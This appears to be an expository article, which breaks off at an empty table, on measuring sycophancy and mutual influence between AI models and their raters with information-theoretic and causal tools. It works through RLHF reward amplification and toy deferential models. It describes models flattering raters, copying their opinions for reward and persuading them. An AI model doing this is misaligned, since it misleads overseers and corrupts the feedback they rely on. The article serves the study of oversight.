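# Information-theoretic measures of an agent's influence on overseers and dependence on them

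## Influence, dependence and the overseer

Developers often train AI systems on human judgement. People score a system's answers or pick the better of two, and training pushes the system toward the kind of answer they approved. An overseer is a person or system whose judgements steer an AI system. Overseers include raters, whose scores and comparisons become reward or training data, as well as users who give feedback and AI agents that supervise other agents.

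A system that earns high reward in this way may have become good at its task or at predicting what its overseers like to hear, and the reward can be the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers have borrowed tools from the study of cause and effect and from information theory, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The same tools apply to the reverse worry, that a system influences the people who judge it.

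The familiar symptom is sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answers toward what a user believes or wants by more than the evidence warrants. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reviews work that attributes this to the training signal, since human raters and preference models both score answers higher when they affirm the user. The paper also considers a milder explanation, that the model takes in information from its context, as it should, but gives the user's position too much weight.

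Counting agreements is not enough, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human preferences. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open platform voted, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which had annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user's claim was valid. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The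 preference for agreement therefore depends a good deal on who judges the answers and what the annotation protocol asks of them.

### How verdicts become reward

The usual route from a human verdict to a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse its two stages. First, raters see a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and choose one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices: a model that learns to predict raters' verdicts and assigns each answer a number, r(x,y). Under the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that y wins depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

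P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)])

If raters pick y over y′ three times out of four, the fitted reward for y exceeds that for y′ by ln 3, or about 1.10.

In the second stage, developers train the system to maximise this reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model they started with. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where β is the strength of optimisation. If the base model gives y and y′ equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model gives y three times in four, just as often as the raters chose it. With β = 2, it gives y nine times in ten, so training has amplified the raters' moderate preference into a strong one.

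This arithmetic applies whatever the raters' reason for liking y, so if they liked it because it agreed with them, agreement grows in the same way. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises when the reward model gives a higher average reward to answers that endorse a user's false belief than to answers that correct it. Under strong optimisation, a few endorsing answers with extremely high reward can increase sycophancy even where the averages favour correction. The shift also scales with how mixed the base model's behaviour is, so it is very small where the base model almost never endorses the false belief.

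Raters can also bias the reward for reasons unrelated to whether an answer agrees with anyone's beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that sustained strain at work may change what raters reward. Raters who share working conditions may all shift in the same direction, and the standard quality check, which looks for disagreement among raters, will then miss the bias.

### Two directions and four questions

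An overseer can influence a system, and the system can influence the overseer. An opinion in the prompt may change a model's answer, and the overseer's verdicts may change its later answers through training. The model's answer may also change what the overseer believes, and so how they judge the next answer. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) treats these two directions of influence as basic capacities of any agent. Plasticity is how much an agent's observations can shape it, and empowerment is how much the agent can shape what it observes.

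How much influence an agent has on its overseer, or the overseer on the agent, can mean several things. The least demanding question is whether the two vary together, for example whether a model's answers match the rater's opinions more often than chance would produce. Answering it takes only a large number of recorded opinions and answers.

It is harder to tell whether changing one would change the other. A model and a rater may agree because both know the right answer, in which case changing the rater's opinion would not change the model's answers. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the ladder of causation, which has three levels: observing that X has some value, intervening on X, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Answering a question about an intervention requires information from the second or third level, so collecting more observational records is not enough.

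One party may be able to influence the other much more than it does. A rater who seldom voices an opinion will leave few traces in a model's records, even if the model would follow any opinion it met. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, distinguish factual influence, which actually occurs, from potential influence, which is the most the connection could carry. They prefer to measure factual influence, partly because estimates of potential influence depend on rare inputs, for which data are sparse. Those rare inputs may be the ones that matter to someone worried about a system's behaviour in unusual circumstances.

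Whether an agent gains by influencing the other party, or by heeding it, depends on the agent's objective. A system may have ample power to sway its rater but gain nothing by doing so. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to identify such incentives from a diagram of the agent's situation.

### Entropy, mutual information and relative entropy

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits, before anyone observes it. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives it by counting how many typical messages a random source can produce, and writes it as S:

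S(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has a lower entropy, −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 0.81 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

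I(X;Y) = S(X) − S(X|Y)

Here S(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the example of a source that sends zeros and ones with equal chance over a channel where noise flips one symbol in a hundred. The receiver's remaining uncertainty is −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) = 0.081 bits per symbol, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits. It is less than 0.99 because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. Shannon then considered noise so heavy that the received symbols had nothing to do with the sent ones. Half of them would still match by chance, but the mutual information would be zero. If a model matches its rater half the time on yes-or-no questions, its answers may likewise be unrelated to the rater's.

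Mutual information is symmetric: X tells exactly as much about Y as Y tells about X. It says nothing about cause.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = S(X|Z) − S(X|Y,Z), is the mutual information between two variables once a third is known. It can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y). Suppose two raters give verdicts X and Y, both copied from an answer key Z that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their verdicts always match, so I(X;Y) = 1 bit. Once the key is known, one verdict adds no information about the other, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0 bits.

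For the opposite case, let X and Z be two independent fair coins and let Y equal 1 exactly when they differ. Knowing X alone leaves Y at even odds, so I(X;Y) = 0. Once Z is also known, X determines Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. This is called synergy, meaning information about a target that two sources carry jointly but neither carries alone. Leaving out the third variable can therefore show a dependence that exists only through that variable, or hide a complete dependence like this one.

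Relative entropy compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

P is the true distribution and Q is the one an observer believes. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and the observer believes it is fair, the relative entropy is 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.19 bits per toss. Witten interprets a larger value as meaning that the observer needs fewer tosses to discover the mistake. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.21 bits, so the order matters. Relative entropy is zero only when the distributions are identical.

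Several other quantities are also relative entropies, including mutual information and the penalty that keeps an RLHF-trained model close to its base model. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the actual joint distribution of X and Y and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent but kept the same individual distributions.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y where X can influence Y directly, and the arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into Y are its parents. Once their values are fixed, Y's distribution does not depend on anything else upstream. The joint distribution is therefore a product of one factor per variable. For the two raters and their answer key, with arrows from Z to X and from Z to Y, the joint distribution is P(z) × P(x|z) × P(y|z).

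An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the system. *Causality, mediation and time* uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's image of surgery, in which the intervention removes the arrows that point into X and leaves the rest of the system alone. Everitt and colleagues adopt a more exact version, in which each variable is a function of its parents and some independent noise, and the intervention replaces X's function with the constant x.

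In the case of the two raters, observing the first rater's verdict and setting it by intervention give different probabilities for the second's. Someone who sees the first rater say 1 can be sure the second does too, so P(Y=1|X=1) = 1. But if an experimenter instructs the first rater to say 1 whatever the key shows, the second still copies the key, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = ½.

An intervention can also appear to have no effect when it does have one. In the two-coin example, Y has even odds whether X is forced to be 1 or 0, although X completely determines Y for each value of Z. Janzing and colleagues use this example to reject measures of causal strength based only on the average shift in Y.

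### One rater and three models

A toy case small enough to work by hand gives every measure the same thing to measure. It has four variables:

- C is the true answer to a question, 0 or 1 with equal chance.
- H is the rater's stated opinion, which equals C with probability 0.9.
- A is the model's answer, which it gives after seeing both C and H.
- R is the reward: 1 if A equals H, and 0 otherwise.

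The graph has five arrows. An arrow runs from C to H because the rater has some grasp of the truth. Arrows run from C and H to A because the model sees both, and from A and H to R because the reward compares the answer with the opinion. The joint distribution is P(c) × P(h|c) × P(a|c,h) × P(r|a,h), and the example assumes that nothing outside the graph affects more than one of these variables.

Three models differ only in the factor P(a|c,h), the rule that turns what the model sees into an answer.

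| Model | Rule | Answers correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-following | A = C | 100% | 0.90 |
| Deferential | A = H | 90% | 1.00 |
| Noisily deferential | A = H with probability 0.9, otherwise the opposite | 82% | 0.90 |

The truth-following model and the noisily deferential model earn the same average reward, although the first loses reward only when the rater is wrong and the second only because of its own noise. A developer who looked only at reward could not tell the first, which is always right, from the second, which is wrong in nearly a fifth of cases, and would prefer the deferential model without noise to both.

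The example gives the model C itself, whereas a real system would usually have only evidence about C. It also omits the model's influence on the rater's opinion, H, because that opinion comes before the answer, A. No arrow runs from A to H, so the model can affect its reward but not what the rater thinks. To represent a rater who changes her mind, the graph would need a second round, with a node for her next opinion and an arrow into it from A. The opinion's influence on the answer is easier to study. An experimenter can toss a coin to decide which opinion the model sees, which cuts the arrow from C to H, and observe the effect on A.

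## Statistical dependence between an overseer's judgements and a system's behaviour

An analyst can compute the mutual information between a rater's opinions and a model's answers from a record of both. In the rater example, C is the true answer, H is the rater's opinion, A is the model's answer and R is the reward for a match. The two possible opinions are equally common, so someone who has not seen the model's answer has 1 bit of uncertainty about H.

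The truth-following model always answers C, and the rater agrees with C nine times in ten. Seeing the answer leaves −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the rater's opinion, so I(A;H) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The deferential model always repeats the opinion, so I(A;H) = 1 bit. The noisily deferential model repeats it nine times in ten, which gives 0.531 bits again. Mutual information, like average reward, therefore doesn't distinguish the truth-following model from the noisily deferential one.

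Conditioning on the true answer does separate them:

| Model | I(A;H) | I(A;H\|C) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-following | 0.531 | 0 |
| Deferential | 1 | 0.469 |
| Noisily deferential | 0.531 | 0.211 |

C determines the truth-following model's answer, so the opinion adds no information. For the deferential model, C leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and the opinion removes all of it. The noisily deferential model agrees with C 82% of the time, which leaves 0.680 bits. Learning the opinion as well reduces this by 0.211 bits, to the 0.469 bits that come from the model's own noise.

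The conditional values come entirely from the rater's mistakes. If she were never wrong, H would equal C, and I(A;H|C) would be 0 even for a model that copied her every time. An analyst also needs the true answers, and many of the questions people ask a model have no reliable answer key. Suppose the key is wrong one time in ten, independently of the rater and the model. Given this key, the truth-following model scores 0.211 bits, the same as the noisily deferential model scores given the true answers. Conditioning on a faulty key removes only part of the dependence that arises because the rater and the model both follow the truth, and the analyst would mistake the rest for deference.

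### Matches that leave no mutual information

The reward depends only on whether the model's answer matches the rater's opinion, yet I(R;H) = 0 for all three models. The deferential model always earns 1, so its reward carries no information. The other two models earn 1 with probability 0.9 whether the opinion is 0 or 1, so their reward carries no information about the opinion.

For the truth-following model, this zero depends on the two true answers being equally common. If the true answer were 1 70% of the time, the chance of a match would be 0.95 after an opinion of 1 and 0.79 after an opinion of 0, and the reward would carry about 0.04 bits of information on the opinion. Although the opinion directly controls the reward, an analyst who kept the opinions and rewards but discarded the answers would find almost no sign of this.

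Mutual information is also zero when the overseer's judgement never varies. Suppose the rater answers 1 to every question, so the deferential model always outputs 1 as well. There is no uncertainty about the rater's opinion for the model's output to reduce, so I(A;H) = 0. The records look just like those of a model that outputs 1 regardless of the rater's opinion. If the rater answers 0 once in a hundred questions, the mutual information rises only to 0.081 bits, although the model still copies her perfectly.

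Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the opinion helps in the second case, where the ratio is 0.081/0.081 = 1, meaning that the answers fully determine the opinion. If the rater always gives the same opinion, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. A low mutual information is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the analyst also reports how much the overseer's judgements varied.

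### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

For the truth-following and the noisily deferential models, the answer and the opinion give synergistic information about the reward R. Neither alone gives any information about R, but together they determine it and so carry 0.469 bits.

Partial information decomposition generalises this idea by splitting the information that two sources provide about a target into four non-negative parts: redundant information, which either source provides alone; the unique information from each source; and synergistic information, which the sources provide only together. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) sets out how these parts relate to the ordinary measures. The mutual information between one source and the target is the sum of that source's unique part and the redundant part. Conditioning on the other source removes the redundant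 part and adds the synergistic part.

Take the model's answer as the target, and the rater's opinion and the truth as the sources:

| Model | Redundant | Unique to H | Unique to C | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-following | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Deferential | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisily deferential | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0 | 0 |

These values follow from the identities alone. In the truth-following model, I(A;H|C) = 0, so the rater's unique part and the synergistic part add up to zero. Both must therefore be zero, which fixes the other two parts. The same reasoning works for the other models because each uses only one source. The rater's unique part is then the dependence that shared knowledge cannot explain.

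A model that uses both sources is harder to decompose. For example, a cautious model might answer 1 only when the truth and the opinion are both 1. Each source alone gives 0.758 bits about its answer, the two together give 0.993, and I(A;H|C) = 0.234. These quantities provide only three independent equations for four unknown parts, so the rater's unique part could be anything from 0 to 0.234 bits, with synergy making up the rest. Getting a single number for the rater's own share requires a further definition, usually of redundancy.

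Researchers have proposed several definitions of redundant information but have not agreed on one. Harder, Salge and Polani (*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, 2012) base theirs on projections in the space of probability distributions. James and Crutchfield (*Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, 2016) show how much the choice can matter. They built two systems of three variables, with two bits in each variable. In one system, every pair of variables shares a bit that the third lacks. In the other, all three variables share one bit, and their remaining bits are related so that any two determine the third. Every entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information has the same value in both systems.

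The original version of the decomposition gives 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit for both systems, even though the sources in the pairwise system have no bit of the target in common. Three later versions give that result only for the other system. For the pairwise system, they give 2 bits of unique information, one from each source. Anyone making a claim about a rater's unique influence should therefore state which definition they use, unless the identities already determine the answer.

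### Directed information

None of these quantities uses the order of events. In a conversation the order is known, and it rules out some directions of influence, since an answer cannot have shaped an opinion that was formed before the answer was given.

Directed information takes account of this. It is a sum over time steps of what one sequence so far tells about the next item of another, beyond that other sequence's own past. For a rater's opinions H₁, …, Hₙ and a model's answers A₁, …, Aₙ, with the opinion first in each round, it is:

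I(H → A) = Σᵢ I(H₁…Hᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to work that Hans Marko began in the 1960s on dialogue between two systems. Marko applied his version to the recorded actions of two monkeys. He described a pattern he called dictator behaviour, in which one monkey produced more information that the past actions of both could not predict, and also passed more information to the other. James Massey gave the current definition in 1990.

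Massey also stated a conservation law, which splits the total mutual information between two sequences into the two directions:

I(H₁…Hₙ ; A₁…Aₙ) = I(H → A) + Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ₋₁ ; Hᵢ | H₁…Hᵢ₋₁)

The last sum measures the flow of information from the model to the rater. Each term includes the model's answers only up to Aᵢ₋₁ because the rater states her i-th opinion before the model gives its i-th answer.

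A two-round example illustrates the law. The rater's first opinion is a fair coin toss, and the model copies each of her opinions with probability 0.9. Suppose first that her second opinion is another, independent toss. Each round then contributes 0.531 bits from rater to model and none from model to rater, so the total is 1.062 bits.

Now suppose the rater adopts the model's first answer as her second opinion. The first round still gives 0.531 bits from rater to model. Her second opinion has 0.469 bits of uncertainty given her first, and the model's first answer removes all of it, so 0.469 bits flow from model to rater. The second round adds nothing from rater to model, so the two directions total exactly 1 bit.

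| Exchange | Rater to model | Model to rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater forms fresh opinions | 1.062 | 0 | 1.062 |
| Rater adopts the model's answer | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1.000 |

The totals are nearly equal, so mutual information alone would hardly distinguish a rater who keeps to her own judgement from one whom the model has persuaded. Directed information does distinguish them, but it understates the model's dependence on the rater in the second exchange. Although the model copies the rater as faithfully in round two as in round one, the second copy adds nothing to the measure because the model's own earlier answer already predicts what the rater will say. Once two parties have converged, there is little directed information in either direction, however closely each still follows the other.

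The conservation law holds only if one of the two sums is delayed by a step. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) stresses that mutual information is not simply the sum of the directed information in the two directions. The undelayed formula includes dependence between items in the same round, so applying it in both directions counts that dependence twice. For the rater with fresh opinions, this would give 1.062 bits each way, and a model that never affected her would appear as influential as she was. Abel and colleagues use a separate arrow symbol for the delayed direction to avoid this mistake. The analyst therefore needs to know who went first in each round.

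### Transfer entropy and shared causes

Physicists and neuroscientists more often use transfer entropy, which Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed independently of any communication problem. It is what one process's past tells about another's next state, given the second process's own past:

T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ ; past of X | past of Y)

The notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) compares the two definitions. Directed information is a sum, so it grows with the length of the record, whereas transfer entropy concerns a single step and usually uses a fixed number of earlier ones. Transfer entropy also leaves out the current item of X, which directed information includes. If each entry in a chat log holds an opinion together with the answer to it, transfer entropy omits the opinion that the model is answering. It would therefore be 0 from rater to model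 for the rater with fresh opinions. Giving every message its own time step avoids the problem.

Schreiber designed transfer entropy to ignore dependence due to a shared history. In one test, he simulated a row of units, each driven by its neighbour on one side. At one coupling strength, all the units settled into a repeating pattern of period two. The mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, although no new information was passing between them. The transfer entropy was zero, because each unit's own past predicted its next state.

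Conditioning on a process's own past does not control for causes outside both processes. In another test, Schreiber analysed recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea and found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but he noted that both signals might have been responding to a common external trigger. The notebook's author complains more generally that these measures seem to ignore confounding, though a paper connecting directed information with graphical causal models had made him less sure.

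The rater example has such a common trigger. If the truth-following model answers two unrelated questions, and the rater gives her opinion before each answer, the directed information from rater to model is 1.062 bits. A model that copies her nine times in ten gives the same value, although her opinions have no effect on the truth-following model's answers. The fact that her opinion came first therefore doesn't show that it influenced the answer.

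If the analyst has a record of the common cause, the remedy is again to condition on it. Schreiber suggested this for transfer entropy, and Tsur and colleagues give the corresponding formula for directed information, which also conditions each term on a third sequence up to the current step. When that sequence is the true answers, the directed information over the two questions falls to 0 bits for the truth-following model and to 0.422 bits for the noisily deferential one.

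Forecasts can also produce directed information without any influence. Tsur and colleagues give the example of a random sequence X and a second sequence Y in which each item equals the next item of X. Over n steps, the directed information is 0 from X to Y and n − 1 bits from Y to X. If X is a rater's verdicts and Y is the guesses of a model that has seen her notes, the figures are the same as if she had copied the model's guesses. A developer who uses directed information to check whether a model is manipulating its overseers could therefore mistake a good predictor for a manipulator.

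### Two counterexamples

James, Barnett and Crutchfield define information flow from X to Y as information now in Y that comes solely from X's past. They argue that, even when no unrecorded factor interferes, transfer entropy can exceed this flow, and that it can also be zero when X does influence Y.

In their example of overstated flow, X is a series of fair coin tosses, and each Yₜ is 1 exactly when Xₜ₋₁ and Yₜ₋₁ differ. One can read X as a rater's instructions, with 1 for "change your answer" and 0 for "keep it", and Y as the answers of a model that always obeys. Each answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the model's earlier answers does not reduce it, because the rater is as likely to ask for a change as not. An observer who also knows the rater's earlier instructions can predict the answer with certainty. The transfer entropy from rater to model is therefore 1 bit.

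The calculation can also start with the instructions. Like the model's earlier answers, they do not help on their own, because "change your answer" is no use to someone who does not know what the answer was. Adding the earlier answers then provides the full bit of information. That bit belongs to the two histories jointly, although this order of calculation makes it appear to come from the model's own past, and an analyst who reads the transfer entropy as flow would credit all of it to the rater.

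This criticism is a sound warning about the word "flow", but it matters little for the question of how far a model depends on its overseer. The model in the example obeys every instruction, and 1 bit per step seems a fair description of that. James and colleagues grant that a positive transfer entropy certainly implies some kind of influence.

Their example of understated influence has three series. X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, and Zₜ is 1 exactly when Xₜ₋₁ and Yₜ₋₁ differ. X can again stand for a rater's instructions, with 1 for "reverse" and 0 for "repeat", Y for a second agent's proposals, and Z for the answers of a model that repeats or reverses each proposal as the rater directs. Neither the instructions nor the proposals help to predict the answer on their own, as with the two coins used earlier to illustrate synergy, and the model's earlier answers do not help either.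 The transfer entropy to the model is therefore 0 from the rater and 0 from the second agent, although together they determine every answer.

This failure is the more serious one for oversight. An analyst with a complete log of the rater's instructions and the model's answers would conclude that the model ignored the rater, even though half of its answers would have been different if the rater had always said "repeat".

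### Conditioning on the other sources

An analyst can take the proposals into account by using causation entropy, which also conditions on the past of the third series. It was originally designed to distinguish direct from indirect influence. If a rater affects a model only through a supervising agent, the transfer entropy from rater to model is positive, but the causation entropy given the agent's messages is zero. In the repeat-or-reverse model, causation entropy is 1 bit from the rater and 1 bit from the second agent, so it detects the influence that transfer entropy missed.

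However, the two values add up to 2 bits, while each answer contains only 1, because causation entropy counts the same joint bit once for each source. James and colleagues conclude that it works here as a measure of influence but overstates flow because, as before, conditioning adds synergy to any unique information. They expect directed information to have the same fault.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, reply that the problem comes from Shannon's mutual information, not from the formula for transfer entropy. Mutual information relates two variables at a time, so any measure built from it will have trouble with three-way dependence. They also examined how common the problem is across the 16 possible rules for two fair binary inputs and one output. Transfer entropy is correct for the six rules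 in which at most one input matters. For two rules, "1 exactly when the inputs differ" and its opposite, it misses the whole bit. For the remaining eight, such as "1 only when both inputs are 1", each input has a transfer entropy of 0.31 bits. These sum to 0.62 bits, while the output entropy is 0.81 bits, so 0.19 bits are missing.

They then evolved small artificial neural circuits in simulation to see which rules turn up in practice. Perfect circuits evolved in 98 of 100 runs for detecting visual motion and in 71 of 100 for locating sounds. The two tasks led to different mixtures of rules. Transfer entropy sometimes missed real connections and sometimes indicated ones that did not exist, and its error rate depended strongly on the task. For a model and its raters, it is not known how often an opinion matters only in combination with something else in the prompt.

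Other repairs are meant to isolate the information that one source alone provides. Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, compute the mutual information conditional on each subset of the other sources and keep the smallest value. In the repeat-or-reverse example, this gives 0 for the rater, 0 for the second agent and 1 bit for the pair. They propose recording a single link from the pair to the target, instead of two links or none. In the original rater example, with C as the only other source, the method gives 0, 0.469 and 0.211 bits for the three models, the same as the rater's unique part.

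*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar result using cryptography. It counts information as flowing from X to Y only if one person who observes X's past and another who observes Y's present could agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper who sees the rest of the system's past listens in. The rate at which they could generate such a key is hard to compute, so the paper uses an upper bound, which is the smallest conditional mutual information across all ways of blurring the eavesdropper's observations. Leaving the observations intact gives the ordinary conditional mutual information, and blurring them completely gives the plain mutual information, so the bound can never exceed either.

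For the model that obeys "change your answer", this bound is 0, because the plain mutual information between the instructions and the next answer is already zero and no blurring can raise the minimum above that. This is the intended result for a measure of localised flow. But the bound would be a poor measure of dependence on an overseer, because it gives a perfectly obedient model the same score as one that ignores its rater. A developer who wants to detect heavy dependence should keep the synergistic part and accept some double counting.

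The values also change with the overseer's habits. Kořenek and colleagues vary how often each input to the "exactly when they differ" rule is 1. Suppose the second agent's proposals stay even but the rater says "reverse" four times in five. The proposals alone then give 0.28 bits about the answer, since an observer can guess that the model will reverse them. The rater's instructions alone still give 0. Once the proposals are known, the instructions give 0.72 bits, down from 1. Someone comparing the figures from two periods might think the model had become less responsive to its rater, even though it follows the same rule throughout.

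All of these repairs require the analyst to list the relevant sources beforehand. Kořenek and colleagues assume such a list and justify it by the order of events or by prior theory. Each source added to the list doubles the number of subsets to check, and Tehrani-Saleh and Adami warn that higher-order calculations also need much more data. If the log of the repeat-or-reverse model omits the second agent's proposals, the analyst cannot condition on them, and the transfer entropy from the rater remains 0 no matter how many rounds the analyst collects.

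## Causal influence and when records can reveal it

The truth-following model and the noisily deferential model produce the same table of opinions and answers. The opinion and answer are both 0 with probability 0.45 and both 1 with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatched combinations has probability 0.05. But if an experimenter sets the rater's opinion to 1, the noisily deferential model answers 1 with probability 0.9, while the truth-following model answers 1 with probability 0.5. No measure computed from the table alone can distinguish the two models, so a measure of causal influence has to use the probabilities that would hold after an intervention.

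### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, start from the way hydrologists track water in a river. They add a tracer that the river does not normally contain, so any tracer found downstream must have come from the point where they added it. Information flow applies the same idea to a causal graph. It keeps the formula for mutual information but replaces each conditional probability with an interventional one:

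I(X → Y) = Σ P(x) P(y|do(x)) log₂ [ P(y|do(x)) / Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y|do(x′)) ]

Removing every "do" gives the ordinary mutual information, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out. For the truth-following model, the chance of each answer is ½ whatever opinion the experimenter sets, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and the flow from H to A is 0. The flow is 1 bit for the deferential model and 0.531 bits for the noisily deferential one.

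An experimenter can also fix other variables, which matters when influence can take more than one route. The rater's opinion H affects the reward R both directly and by changing the answer. The flow from H to R over both routes together is 0 for all three models, because the opinion the experimenter sets doesn't change the probability that a model earns a reward of 1. That probability is 1 for the deferential model, 0.9 for the noisily deferential model and 0.5 for the truth-following model. If the experimenter also fixes the answer, the opinion alone determines the reward, and the flow is 1 bit.

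*Direct and Indirect Effects* describes the flow as a measure of total effect when no variables are fixed, and of controlled direct effect when some are. To isolate the direct effect, the experimenter must fix enough variables to block every indirect route. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) adopts this condition from Ay and Polani.

Janzing and colleagues object that the result then depends on how the two causes came to be related. If the rater copied the model's answer, instead of the model copying her opinion, the records of opinions, answers and rewards would be the same as the deferential model's. The reward would still depend on the opinion and the answer in the same way. But fixing the answer would now fix the opinion too, so the flow from opinion to reward would fall from 1 bit to 0.

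### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues instead measure an arrow by the effect of removing it. They treat the arrow from X to Y as a wire that carries the value of X. Someone cuts the wire and feeds the open end with random values, which have the same overall distribution as X but are independent of everything else. Causal strength is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. If Z stands for Y's other parents, this comes to:

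Strength(X → Y) = D(P‖P_cut) = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂ [ P(y|x,z) / Σₓ′ P(y|x′,z) P(x′) ]

Their example is a vaccine that older people request more often and that protects them less well. Cutting the arrow from the request to the infection means giving out the same number of doses at random. For a rater and a model, a developer who can rerun the model can cut the corresponding arrow by shuffling the opinions among the questions, so that the model sees an opinion given about a different question.

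Before the cut, the opinion completely determines the deferential model's answer. After the cut, the answer is a fair coin toss, so the strength of H → A is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The noisily deferential model's answer also becomes a fair coin toss, but the opinion left 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it before the cut, so the strength is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The truth-following model answers as before, so the strength is 0.

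Janzing and colleagues justify the definition by showing that it has five properties they consider natural:

- If an arrow has zero strength, the graph without that arrow still fits the distribution.
- If the graph consists only of X → Y, the strength is the mutual information I(X;Y).
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its parents and on the joint distribution of those parents.
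- The strength of X → Y is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Y's other parents.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must have all five properties. Information flow lacks the third, as the example of the rater who copies the model shows. It also has no chain rule, which would let an analyst add up the contributions of several sources step by step. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) derives a measure that has a chain rule and the properties that Janzing and colleagues proposed.

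The fourth property explains why conditioning on the truth gave such low figures for deference. For the deferential model, I(A;H|C) is only 0.469 bits because it comes entirely from the rater's mistakes. Cutting the arrow also removes the correct opinions the model relied on, which accounts for the other 0.531 bits.

| Model | I(A;H) | I(A;H\|C) | Strength of H → A | Strength of H → R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
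| Truth-following | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deferential | 1 | 0.469 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisily deferential | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.531 | 1 |

The last column shows the opinion's direct effect on the reward, which mutual information did not detect. Cutting the arrow from the opinion to the reward means the reward compares the model's answer with an unrelated coin toss, so it is 1 half the time. When the arrow is intact, the opinion and the answer determine the reward, so the strength is 1 bit for all three models. This includes the deferential model, whose reward is always 1 only because the reward depends on the same opinion that the model has copied.

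Causal strength also gives a single value for the cautious model, which answers 1 only when the truth and the opinion are both 1, whereas the decomposition into unique and synergistic parts only narrowed the rater's share to between 0 and 0.234 bits. The model always answers 0 when the truth is 0, and its answer matches the opinion when the truth is 1. The strength is therefore 0 bits in half the cases and 1 bit in the other half, which averages to 0.5 bits.

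The joint strength of several arrows can exceed the sum of their separate strengths. Janzing and colleagues describe a decoder that receives several copies of one bit and outputs the majority value. A panel of three raters who always agree works the same way if their majority verdict becomes the reward. Cutting any one rater's arrow changes nothing, because the other two raters outvote the random replacement, so each arrow has zero strength. Cutting all three arrows together gives a strength of 1 bit. A developer who tested the raters one at a time would wrongly conclude that the reward depended on none of them.

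The total can also exceed the information in the source. If a hundred models each copy the same rater's yes-or-no opinion, the hundred arrows have a combined strength of 100 bits, although her opinion contains only 1 bit. The total describes how much of the system would change rather than how much information she supplied.

### Predicting an answer and depending on an opinion

Causal strength and directed information can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in each round the rater copies the model's previous answer and the model copies the rater's previous opinion, each with error probability ε. Janzing and colleagues analyse this exchange, adapted from an example by Ay and Polani. The figures below are for the rater's influence on the model in one step.

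| Copying error | Directed information | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|
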